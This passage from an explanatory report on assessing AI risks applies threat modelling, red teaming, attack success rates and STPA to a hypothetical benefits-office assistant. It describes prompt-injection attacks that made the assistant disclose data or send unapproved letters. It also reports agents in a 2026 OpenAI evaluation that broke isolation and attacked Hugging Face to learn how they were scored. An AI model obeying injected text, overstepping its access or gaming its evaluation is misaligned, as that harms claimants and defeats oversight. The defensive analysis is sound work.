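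The probability that at least one route succeeds is 1 − (0.78 × 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.27.

In the first row, the 0.9 is a guess based on two neighbouring cities that found such documents last year. The 0.3 comes from a small test in which the assistant obeyed three of ten doctored agreements. The 0.8 comes from a test in which a tester asked the email tool to send ten files to an outside address, and the mail server rejected two because they were too large.

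The test used only ten documents, so a result of three in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. That would put the probability for the whole route between 5% and 47%. The office should report this range, because the test is too small to support a figure as precise as 22%.

Multiplying is correct if each number is the probability of a step *given that the earlier steps have happened*. The office measured the steps separately and assumed that they were independent. They may not be, because an attacker skilled enough to write text that the assistant obeys probably also knows to ask for a small file. Even so, the probability of all three steps happening is at most 0.3, the probability of the least likely step.

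Repeated attempts matter more, because the 0.9 is the probability that *at least one* malicious attachment arrives. If ten arrive, and each has a 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 94% if the attempts are independent. But these attempts are not independent either. If the assistant ignores a document once, it may ignore all ten copies, and an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it. A 30% success rate in a test could therefore mean that three attackers in ten succeed almost every time.

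Assuming that safeguards fail independently can also make them look better than they are. Two filters that each miss one malicious document in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their errors were unrelated, but perhaps almost one in ten if both use the same language model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* notes that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

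The tree helps the office compare remedies even with poor estimates. If the email tool checked for a caseworker's approval, the third probability might fall from 0.8 to 0.05, and the figure for the route from 22% to about 1%. A mail filter that halved the first probability would only reduce the figure to 11%. The approval check is the better remedy whatever the true value of the 0.3, because that number scales both results by the same factor.

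### Attack trees for a healthcare assistant

Two analyses of a hypothetical healthcare assistant show how to build such trees without inventing probabilities. The assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside services such as translators. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) first collects threats with STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP list, then arranges them under three goals an attacker might have: interfering with medical procedures, obtaining health records, or making the system unavailable.

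For each route, they separated what must already be true, what the attacker does and what happens as a result. They broke the vague label "indirect prompt injection" into these parts: the system uses an outside source without checking it, an attacker hides an instruction there, and the assistant recommends a drug that the patient must not take. This is close to a complete harm scenario. Separating the parts also showed that different attacks can depend on the same weakness. For example, planting false entries in a medical database also depends on the system using sources without checking them.

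They rated the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplied them. For the first goal, the results were:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data influences another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The likelihood ratings depend on how much medical and technical knowledge an attacker needs. Misdiagnosis gets a 4 because the easiest way to cause it, typing an instruction to the assistant, requires little of either. All the ratings are Nagaraja and Bahsi's own judgements, which they plan to check with clinicians and security practitioners. Multiplying the ratings also has the same mathematical weakness as the risk priority number in FMEA.

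In a second analysis of the same assistant, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, took their ratings from a standard system for scoring software vulnerabilities, called CVSS. Its exploitability score is:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors are how remotely someone can attack, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a victim has to do something, such as click a link. For each step in a tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi used the values of a similar published vulnerability. If there were alternative steps, they took the highest score, because an attacker will choose the easiest. If several steps all had to succeed, they took the lowest score, because the hardest step limits the attacker.

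For prompt injection, an attacker first needs a way to get text to the model. Infecting a clinician's computer scored 3.89, the maximum. Taking over a clinician's account and being a malicious user each scored 2.84, and two other ways scored less. The injection itself scored 3.89, so the whole route also scored 3.89.

Under these rules, improving one safeguard can leave the score of the whole route unchanged. Stronger login checks reduce the score for taking over an account from 2.84 to 1.23, but the route stays at 3.89 because the attacker can still infect the computer. Nagaraja and Bahsi conclude that very different attacks often pass through a few shared choke points, where a defence lowers the score of the whole route.

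Taking the lowest score avoids treating ratings as probabilities, but it gives an attack with five difficult steps the same score as an attack with one. Logs and alarms may limit the damage, but they do not change the score. Where no published vulnerability matched an attack on a language model, Nagaraja and Bahsi had to choose a similar one, so some of the subjectivity remains. Neither analysis tested the attacks on a working system.

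### Misuse of a system to harm others

For the second task, the team describes an actor, the actor's goal, the steps towards it and what the AI system adds at each step. The comparison is with what the actor could do *without* the system. Consider a fraud group that wants to collect benefits in other people's names by sending forged applications in bulk:

| Step | Without AI | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
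| Obtain identities | The group buys a stolen list | Nothing |
| Write applications and forge payslips | One person produces about ten a day, with similar wording | A general-purpose language model writes thousands, all different |
| Get past the first check | Caseworkers notice when a story sounds familiar | The office's assistant reads each application separately and never compares them |
| Learn from refusals | Replies take weeks | The assistant shortens this to days, so the group soon learns which payslips pass |
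| Collect the money | The group needs bank accounts that nobody can trace to it | Nothing |

AI helps with three of the five steps, one of them through another company's model. The group is still limited mainly by how many bank accounts it can get. Checking whether several claims name the same account may therefore prevent more fraud than detecting AI-written text.

For the same reason, a test of a model's abilities is not an estimate of harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* treats capability scores as an input to a risk model. Evidence that a model can forge a convincing payslip matters a great deal if forgery was what held the group back, but very little if the group already had a good forger.

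The team should then ask who gets hurt. Genuine claimants wait longer because of the forged applications. A person whose identity the group used may apply a year later and be told that they already receive support. The office's response can also cause harm. If the office blocks every application from an address that appears more than three times, it will shut out the residents of a homeless shelter.

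Threat modelling suits this kind of harm because it starts with what a person wants to do. An FMEA team will be satisfied when the lookup tool returns the right record, but a team that has a vindictive former partner in mind will ask what a caseworker could do with a tool that works perfectly. The caseworker could already open one record by hand, but with the assistant they can search hundreds of records for any mention of a child's new school.

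Catalogues are less help here. Most entries in ATLAS and the OWASP list describe attacks on AI systems, so a team using them could easily miss an authorised employee with a grudge. For fraud, MITRE's *Blog Posts* describe a separate framework of fraudsters' tactics and techniques, which could help a team fill in the steps. The actors and their motives have to come from people who know the work, such as a caseworker with ten years' experience, who has probably met most of them.

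### Automated threat modelling

Several research groups have built tools that read a diagram and produce a list of threats. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, A for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. ASTRIDE uses three models that can interpret images to examine the diagram separately, and a language model to combine their answers.

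The evidence for ASTRIDE is thin. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 computer-generated examples. They report how the models' errors fell during training and show some results from before and after. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in a diagram. After training, it also found corrupted context and unsafe tool use. But the training curves showed signs that the model was fitting its examples too closely, and Bandara and colleagues do not measure what share of expert-identified threats the tool would find.

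Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used a better test. They took two applications that their makers had deliberately filled with security weaknesses, so the correct answers were known in advance. They then compared Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which works from a fixed library, with their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses the language model GPT-5:

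| Weaknesses covered | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA, diagram and description only | ThreMoLIA, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud application (7) | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Banking application (63) | 35 | 46 | 58 |

Ten of the banking application's weaknesses were in an AI customer-support feature. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, while ThreMoLIA's best versions found them all. This is strong evidence that a fixed library of older threats is not enough for AI systems. The best result for the banking application came from combining two runs that also used project documents.

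The comparison has some limitations. Adamov and colleagues developed one of the two tools, and they did not count false alarms. The applications may have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk. Still, 65 of 70 weaknesses (93%) is far above the 35% that the student teams found on a different system, and newer models may do better.

Results on other tasks are less encouraging. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G networks into STRIDE's categories. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable use. Zhang and colleagues used their STRIDE categories to write rules for two code-scanning programs, then tested the rules on 217 known weaknesses that they had not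 used to write them. One program's detection rate rose from 21.7% to 66.8%, and the other's from 13.8% to 75.1%. On current code, however, the rules produced so many false alarms that people had to do a lot of sorting.

These tools mainly shift people's time from listing threats, which now takes minutes, to the harder task of deciding which ones are real. Mbaka and Tuma's pilot with ChatGPT suggested that people may not do this well. The benefits office could reduce the problem by asking for a complete route from attacker to injured person for each threat, and rejecting any threat without one.

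The quality of the result also depends on what the office gives the tool. ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the bank's weaknesses when it had only the diagram and description, and 54 when it also had some project documentation. But more documents can also mislead a tool, for example if it treats the intended limits in the benefits office's procedure manual as the real ones.

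## Red teaming

A threat model lists attacks that might work. In *red teaming*, people or programs test whether they do by trying to make a running system behave harmfully. The name comes from war games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. AI red teams also play users with no hostile intent, because such users can set off a harmful response by accident.

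### Planning the exercise

An organisation has nine choices to make. At the benefits office, they could look like this:

| Choice | The office's decision |
|---|---|
| Target | The whole assistant with every safeguard switched on, in a copy of the office's system that holds 200 invented claimants |
| Harms sought | A claimant's file leaves the office; a letter goes out without approval; someone learns that another person has applied |
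| Team | Two security testers, two caseworkers, an adviser from a women's shelter and a former claimant |
| Access | Everyone can email the assistant. The security testers also see the data-flow diagram and the tools' settings |
| Instructions | One page with the three harms, some examples and the limits. The last two days are free for anything else |
| Budget | Two weeks, with 20 tries for each promising attack |
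| Scoring | The mail server's record shows whether a letter went out. Two people read every reply that might disclose something |
| Reporting | The exact text, the number of tries and successes, who would get hurt and how badly |
| Retest | After the fixes, the team repeats every attack that worked, tries variations and sends ordinary applications |

The choice of target limits which weaknesses a red team can find. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's tests of both bare models and complete products. In one video-processing product, an outdated piece of ordinary video software could give an attacker access to internal resources, a weakness that testing the model alone would not have revealed.

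Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from a harm and work backwards to the ways someone could cause it, because the findings are then more likely to matter in practice. They also recommend trying simple attacks first, because real attackers usually do. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused illegal requests in text, but often complied when the request appeared in an image. The benefits office receives scanned documents all day, so its testers should try attacks in images as well as typed text.

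Asking who could suffer what harm, and who or what would cause it, helps in choosing a team. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests a question like this for each area of testing. OpenAI has used outside experts since 2022 and has prioritised different areas for different models, including natural science and cybersecurity for a language model, and misinformation and bias for an image generator. A security specialist at the benefits office might not notice that a letter would mislead a claimant about the right to appeal, but a caseworker probably would.

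The timing of red teamers' access involves a trade-off. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing an early version without safeguards can show what a model can do, but the findings may be out of date by the time the product is ready. A test after launch covers exactly what users get, but the product may already have hurt somebody. An impact assessment needs a test of the last version before launch and another once the system is in service.

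Testers should record each finding in a fixed format. OpenAI asks for the exact exchange, the type of harm, the level of risk and the reasons for that level. The benefits office should also record the number of tries, so that a reader can tell an attack that worked once in two tries from one that worked once in two hundred.

### What the benefits office finds

In the first week, a tester writes as a man whose partner has secretly applied for support so that she can leave him. He asks directly whether she has a claim, and the assistant declines to answer all 20 times. The tester then has 20 conversations about the household's rent, each about fifteen emails long. In three of them, one of the assistant's draft replies mentions "the other claim at this address". The colleague playing the caseworker has four minutes to review each draft and approves all three.

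Another tester gives the assistant a letter and claims that a caseworker has approved it. The letter tells a different claimant that their support has ended. The assistant sends it in four of 20 tries, because the email tool doesn't check for approval. A claimant who believed the letter might give up a home they could still afford.

The software company then changes the email tool to require a recorded approval, limits the lookup tool to the applicant's own record, and adds a filter that blocks messages that look threatening or manipulative. In the retest, neither attack works in 20 tries. But the shelter adviser also sends 20 ordinary applications from people who have left violent homes, and the filter blocks 11 of them because they quote the threats the applicants received. No caseworker sees the blocked applications, and the applicants get no reply.

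The filter is the most serious of the three problems because it would harm people every week without any attacker. It also came from a fix, so the retest needs ordinary cases as well as old attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that mitigations can introduce new risks and recommend repeated rounds of testing and fixing. The office could keep the filter but have it send suspicious messages to a person instead of discarding them.

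### People, programs and the public

The benefits office could also use an automated red teamer, usually a language model that writes attacks and revises them when they fail. Microsoft built a free program called PyRIT for this because its team could no longer test every product by hand. PyRIT generates variations on an attack, runs them and scores the responses. Testers can also use it to repeat an attack enough times to estimate how likely the attack is to work.

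*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attacks on a platform of security challenges. Automated attacks succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%, although only 3–5% of users automated anything. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of automation, since people who can program an attack are likely to be more skilled already. The challenges also had definite solutions, unlike the question of whether a letter would frighten a claimant.

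*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two more reasons for caution. Competition entrants range from beginners to experts, so their average performance is a poor guide to what an expert could do. A program may also make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, so it can have a low success rate per attempt even if it finds more weaknesses per hour.

People are still better than programs at deciding what is worth testing. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by having it compete against defending models. It is among the strongest such programs, but the paper acknowledges that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would miss. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found language models unreliable as judges in specialised fields such as medicine. At the benefits office, people can invent the situations and a program can produce variations.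 Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar mix of human and automated work at OpenAI.

A third option is to invite the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024. The first, run with the US standards agency NIST, was open to any adult resident, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get three language models to give harmful advice about food, make errors in travel plans or reveal the endings of films. Thirty of the highest scorers were then eligible for the second exercise, at a security conference, where participants tested office software from four companies. In the third, led by Singapore, participants looked for bias across nine countries and languages.

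Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams are often too uniform and rely on the developer's idea of harm instead of the users'. Public exercises can also help small companies that could not afford a red team. These are good reasons to broaden a team, but the paper does not report how many harms the public found that an in-house team had missed. A city could not safely open its real case records to the public, but it could pay ten claimants to spend a day with the test copy.

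### Attack success rate and repeated tries

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produce the targeted bad behaviour. A low rate can sound reassuring, but most attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per try | In 10 tries | In 100 tries |
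|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

The false claim of approval worked in four of 20 tries, or 20%. At that rate, someone who sent ten such emails would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one letter out, if the tries were independent.

One wording of an attack may work almost every time and another never, so the office should record both how many different attacks it tried and how often each one succeeded.

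Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much an average success rate can leave out. They sent 100 harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, under 49 settings that controlled how random its answers were, and repeated each request 49 times. At most settings, a single try succeeded about 20% of the time. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the answers became more random. Many requests that had almost no chance of success now had a small chance on each try, which over 49 tries adds up to a large chance of at least one success.

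### Two competitions

The largest body of evidence on agents comes from competitions run by the company Gray Swan with the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first competition, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke every type of rule at least once.

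Attacks hidden in outside material such as documents worked far more often than attacks in direct conversation:

| What the attacker wanted | Direct | Hidden in outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| A forbidden action, such as an unauthorised purchase | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not taken part. With one query per type of bad behaviour, the models misbehaved in 20% to 60% of the types. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the result applies to an attacker with a good collection of attacks, not to one starting from nothing. But such collections circulate, and many attacks worked on several models with few changes.

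The second competition covered only prompt injection through outside material, and its results appeared in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026). This time an attack counted only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, an email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

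| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of repeated attempts. Only one attempt in 200 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but over about 12,000 attempts, attackers defeated it in a third of the scenarios. Successes came at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

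Because of the concealment rule, the rates understate the harm that an impact assessment needs to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the remaining conditions in about half of those. If the benefits office's assistant sent a tenant's file to a landlord and then admitted it, the landlord would still have the file.

On the other hand, the participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for attacks with a single message. That seems too strong, because many participants were inexperienced and a determined expert might do better. They also warn that the rates do not measure how secure a model is in real use, which is easier to accept.

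The competition also shows that attack attempts can be far from independent. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally defeated, at least half worked again, whereas only 0.5% to 1.3% of all attempts against the Claude models had succeeded. Attacks that defeated Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that defeated the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A tester with a limited budget should therefore start with attacks that have worked on a well-defended model.

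### Results on newer models

These models are no longer the latest. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a larger public challenge against agents as customers use them. Other evidence suggests that newer models resist known attacks better, but attackers who adapt still succeed.

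*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as agents that operate a web browser. None of the 140 multi-step attacks succeeded, nor did any of the 40 attempts to reproduce well-known attacks from earlier papers, some of which had reported success rates above 50% on older models. Similarly, *GPT-Red*'s attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

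However, a model can easily pass a fixed set of attacks if its developer has seen them. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a study of twelve defences. The attack success rate was originally reported as near zero for most of them, but it exceeded 90% for most once the attackers adapted to the defence. The paper also cites Google's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, where an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts succeeded in 40% of scenarios. When the attacker used only text that imitates the structure of a conversation, it succeeded in 64%, so the more general search had evidently not made full use of that type of attack.

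The benefits office can reasonably prefer a model with a good record, but it should not choose one just because a published test reported zero successful attacks. It still needs the approval check on the email tool, which works even when the model obeys the attacker.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

In the 2025 competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the organisers reported an overall rate of 12.7% because they divided successes by sessions, and a session can include many attempts. The 2026 competition counted individual attempts and had an overall rate of 3.2%. The unit, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed between the two competitions, so the drop from 27.1% for hidden attacks in 2025 to 3.2% overall in 2026 does not show that agents became eight times safer.

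Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in published research. One paper reported that its attack succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an established rival. But the new attack counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the rival was judged on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each, and 83% eventually worked. In another study, the best of 17 elaborate attacks had scored 88% with a similar number of tries, though with a different judge. Repeated tries may therefore explain much of the success credited to the design of these attacks.

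Exercises also differ in what they count as harmful. One widely used set of 160 requests labelled harmful includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten of its requests about politics and found that only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if answered. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate even when its answers are harmless.

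Finally, the judge makes mistakes. If *a* is the true success rate, *c* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average:

observed rate = *c* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. If *c* is 76% and *f* is 16% for the first system, its observed rate is 46%. If they are 90% and 30% for the second, its observed rate is 60%. The second system looks worse only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately for each system. For the benefits office, it is simpler to rely on the mail server's record wherever possible, because it shows directly whether a letter went out.

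A comparison is most trustworthy when one team runs the same attacks on two versions of one system, with the same number of tries and the same judge. The office's retest does this, so the office can conclude that the approval check helped, but not that its assistant is safer than another city's.

### How instructions shape the findings

Testers mostly look for what their instructions mention. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 on automation. The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, examples, definitions of harm, the expertise required and the time allowed. They ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words.

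To measure the effect, they took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail. This gave 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models, making 22,500 attacks in all. Another model judged the responses, with these results:

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
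|---|---|
| How precisely they name the harm | Broadly 18.3%, moderately 16.1%, very precisely 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The averages combine results that differed by type of harm. Greater precision reduced success for harms to autonomy and to the body, and only psychological harm showed the rebound at the most precise level. On one well-defended model, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, while those that named a specific danger succeeded about 5% of the time, probably because the name alone made the model refuse.

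Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as the 1.31 for changing the model under test. Finding little in an exercise may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the system. They conclude that a success rate cannot be interpreted without the instructions used, and that anyone who cannot publish those instructions should at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions.

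The direction of some of these effects is less certain than the table suggests. The examples and definitions were part of the five original texts, so another feature of those texts could explain the differences. The instructions and the model under test together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in outcomes. The attackers were also programs, which may react to wording differently than people do. However, a second run with a stronger attacker reproduced the main patterns.

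The benefits office could divide its testers into two groups. One would get a page naming the three harms with examples, and the other a single sentence asking them to find any way the assistant could hurt someone. The second group has a better chance of noticing the filter, which nobody would have put on a list of attacks.

### The variety of successful attacks

An attack success rate measures how often a system fails, but testers also need to know how many different ways it fails. Damianakis and Psounis illustrate the difference with an earlier tool, ASPIRE. It had a higher success rate when it concentrated on attacks that were already working than when it explored new ones (45.5% versus 40.0%), but it found far fewer distinct weaknesses (24 versus 81).

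Their own program, AutoPI, starts with 34 prompt injection techniques, divided into 132 more specific forms. It tries every form in each scenario and then reworks the attempts that failed. Besides the success rate, it reports *coverage*, the share of techniques that worked at least once. Against one openly available model, AutoPI reached more than 90% coverage, while none of the programs they compared it with exceeded 65%. One of those programs had a higher success rate than AutoPI's most comparable version. AutoPI also found a greater variety of attacks than the others against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant model in the study.

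Coverage depends on the catalogue of techniques, and AutoPI has an advantage when the catalogue used to measure coverage also guides its search. A technique missing from the catalogue would add nothing to coverage, even if it worked every time. Coverage is still useful because it shows which known techniques nobody has tried.

Variety and reliability can trade off in a similar way. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had language models attack the same deliberately vulnerable software in 400 runs. The most reliable, Gemini Flash-Lite, fully succeeded in 85% of its runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 56%, but took a different path in 98 of its 100 runs. Gemini Flash-Lite would be better for checking whether a fix works, and GPT-4o-mini for finding vulnerabilities.

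Variety also matters when an organisation evaluates a defence. In the ASPIRE tests, the defence that most reduced the attack success rate removed only 12.5% of the distinct weaknesses. At the benefits office, a filter that caught the most common wording of a false approval could halve the success rate but miss every other wording.

### Jailbreaks and tool abuse

Red teaming suits jailbreaks and tool abuse because nobody can reliably predict from a design how a language model will respond to a particular text. The data-flow diagram shows that the assistant could send an unapproved letter, but only a test can show whether a polite lie is enough to make it do so, and roughly how often. Red teaming also suits these harms because a tester knows within minutes whether the assistant gave forbidden advice or sent the letter.

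Conversations that develop over many messages are especially hard to foresee. In the benefits office's test, the assistant refused the direct question 20 times, so it would have scored perfectly on a checklist of single questions. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of test prompts. They found that, when thinking about risk, practitioners tended to overlook the setting, the type of interaction and the particular user, although risks also arise in long exchanges and across languages and cultures.

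Red teaming is much weaker at finding harms that develop slowly or depend on working conditions. A two-week test would not show that caseworkers gradually stop reading the drafts, and a tester who plays a caseworker for an afternoon is probably more alert than a real one in November. Testers could find the payslip error by submitting irregular payslips, but trying to attack the assistant would not lead them to think of doing so.

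### Red teaming for show

Some critics argue that red teaming often serves to reassure the public more than to reduce risk. Majumdar and colleagues say it began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, including whether the plan was a good idea. In AI, it has mostly become a search for flaws in finished models. They argue that red teaming is performative unless the organisation tracks each finding, prioritises it, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused new problems.

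The criticism is fair when a company announces that "experts tested the system" and says nothing more. It applies less to a report that gives the version tested, the instructions, the number of tries, the fixes and the retest results, because an outsider can then see what the exercise covered. How the work is organised also matters. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. This keeps the testers independent, but a problem can easily go unfixed if no product team has time for it. Before the test begins, the benefits office should name a person and set a deadline for each finding, and decide which results would delay the launch.

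Majumdar and colleagues would also start much earlier, by asking whether the office needs AI for this task. If a red team raises that question two weeks before launch, after the city has signed the contract, the city is unlikely to consider it.

### When a test does harm

A test can also harm people outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of its agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn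 how the evaluation scored them. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task but still took part.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand long transcripts to analyse. They used AI agents for much of the reading, and these were often unreliable, so some details may be wrong. In its own technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals, and sets out plans for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

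The evaluation measured the agents' abilities and was not red teaming in the usual sense, but the same precautions apply because an automated red teamer is also an agent with a goal and a reason to look for shortcuts. The benefits office's test copy should have no connection to real case records or the city's mail server, and every outgoing letter should go to a test mailbox. Someone should watch the log during automated runs and have the authority to stop them. The office should also check that each task is possible before giving it to an agent.

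Bullwinkel and colleagues note that red teamers may see a lot of disturbing material and need to be able to step away and get support. At the benefits office, this applies most to the shelter adviser, who has to write 20 accounts of violence for the retest.

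## Harms with no failure and no attacker

An AI system can hurt people even if it works as designed, nobody attacks it and all its data goes to the right places. *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), by Government Communications, the British government team that built an AI tool called Assist for civil servants who work in communications, includes invented examples of such harms. In one, an organisation automates all of an employee's easy tasks. The tool does them well, but those tasks had been a rest from the difficult ones, and the employee becomes exhausted and less productive. In another, a manager has to check an AI system's scores for job applicants. The scores look plausible, so the manager never changes one, and any bias in them affects the shortlist.

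The second example shows why human review is often a weak safeguard. Government Communications says reviewers need enough time, the relevant expertise and the authority to challenge the system. The toolkit therefore includes questions about working conditions, such as whether time pressure could stop people from checking, what perverse incentives the tool could create, and whether people could lose skills the organisation still needs. The examples are thought experiments, so they show what could happen but not how often. Still, a team can go through the questions in an afternoon.

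### The four steps of STPA

STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) is a more systematic way to find such harms. It looks for unsafe decisions and interactions, even where no part has failed. It comes from an accident model that the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, recount. In this model, safety depends on how people, machines and organisations control one another, so an analyst cannot establish it by checking each part separately. The analysis has four steps:

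1. *Identify the losses.* A loss is the loss of something that people value, such as income, privacy or a fair hearing. The team also lists *hazards*, which in STPA are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad conditions.
2. *Draw the control structure.* This diagram shows who or what directs whom. A *controller* can be a person, an organisation or a program. It takes *control actions* that limit what something below it does, and receives *feedback* in return.
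3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* For each control action, the team asks whether harm could follow if the controller does not take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, or takes it too early or too late. If the action continues over time, the controller could also stop too soon or go on too long.
4. *Write loss scenarios.* The team works out why a controller might act this way. It may lack feedback, misunderstand what it controls or follow a bad rule. The team then turns each explanation into a safety requirement.

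STPA does not ask for probabilities, so the team doesn't have to guess how often a caseworker will make a bad decision.

### Eighty drafts a day

Suppose each caseworker at the benefits office receives 80 drafts a day. Spending four minutes on each draft takes five hours and 20 minutes, which is all the time left after calls and meetings. Reading a whole file takes about ten minutes, so reading all 80 files would take more than 13 hours.

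The team starts with one loss, that eligible people go without support, and one hazard, that the office issues decisions no person has considered. It then draws the control structure, which looks like this as a table:

| Controller | Control action | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| City council | Sets a target for waiting times | Manager | The average wait each month |
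| Manager | Assigns 80 drafts a day | Caseworker | The number of claims closed |
| Caseworker | Approves or corrects a draft | Assistant | The draft and a monthly income |
| Assistant | Sends the approved letter | Claimant's support | None. Appeals go to a separate team |

Even before the third step, the last column shows that nobody who sets or meets a target finds out whether the decisions were right.

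For the action "approve", the third step gives these results:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The caseworker leaves a correct award in the queue for weeks because the file is long |
| Wrongly given | The caseworker approves a refusal without reading the file, although the household has exceptional costs |
| Badly timed | The caseworker approves a refusal on Monday, although the claimant has until Friday to send another document |

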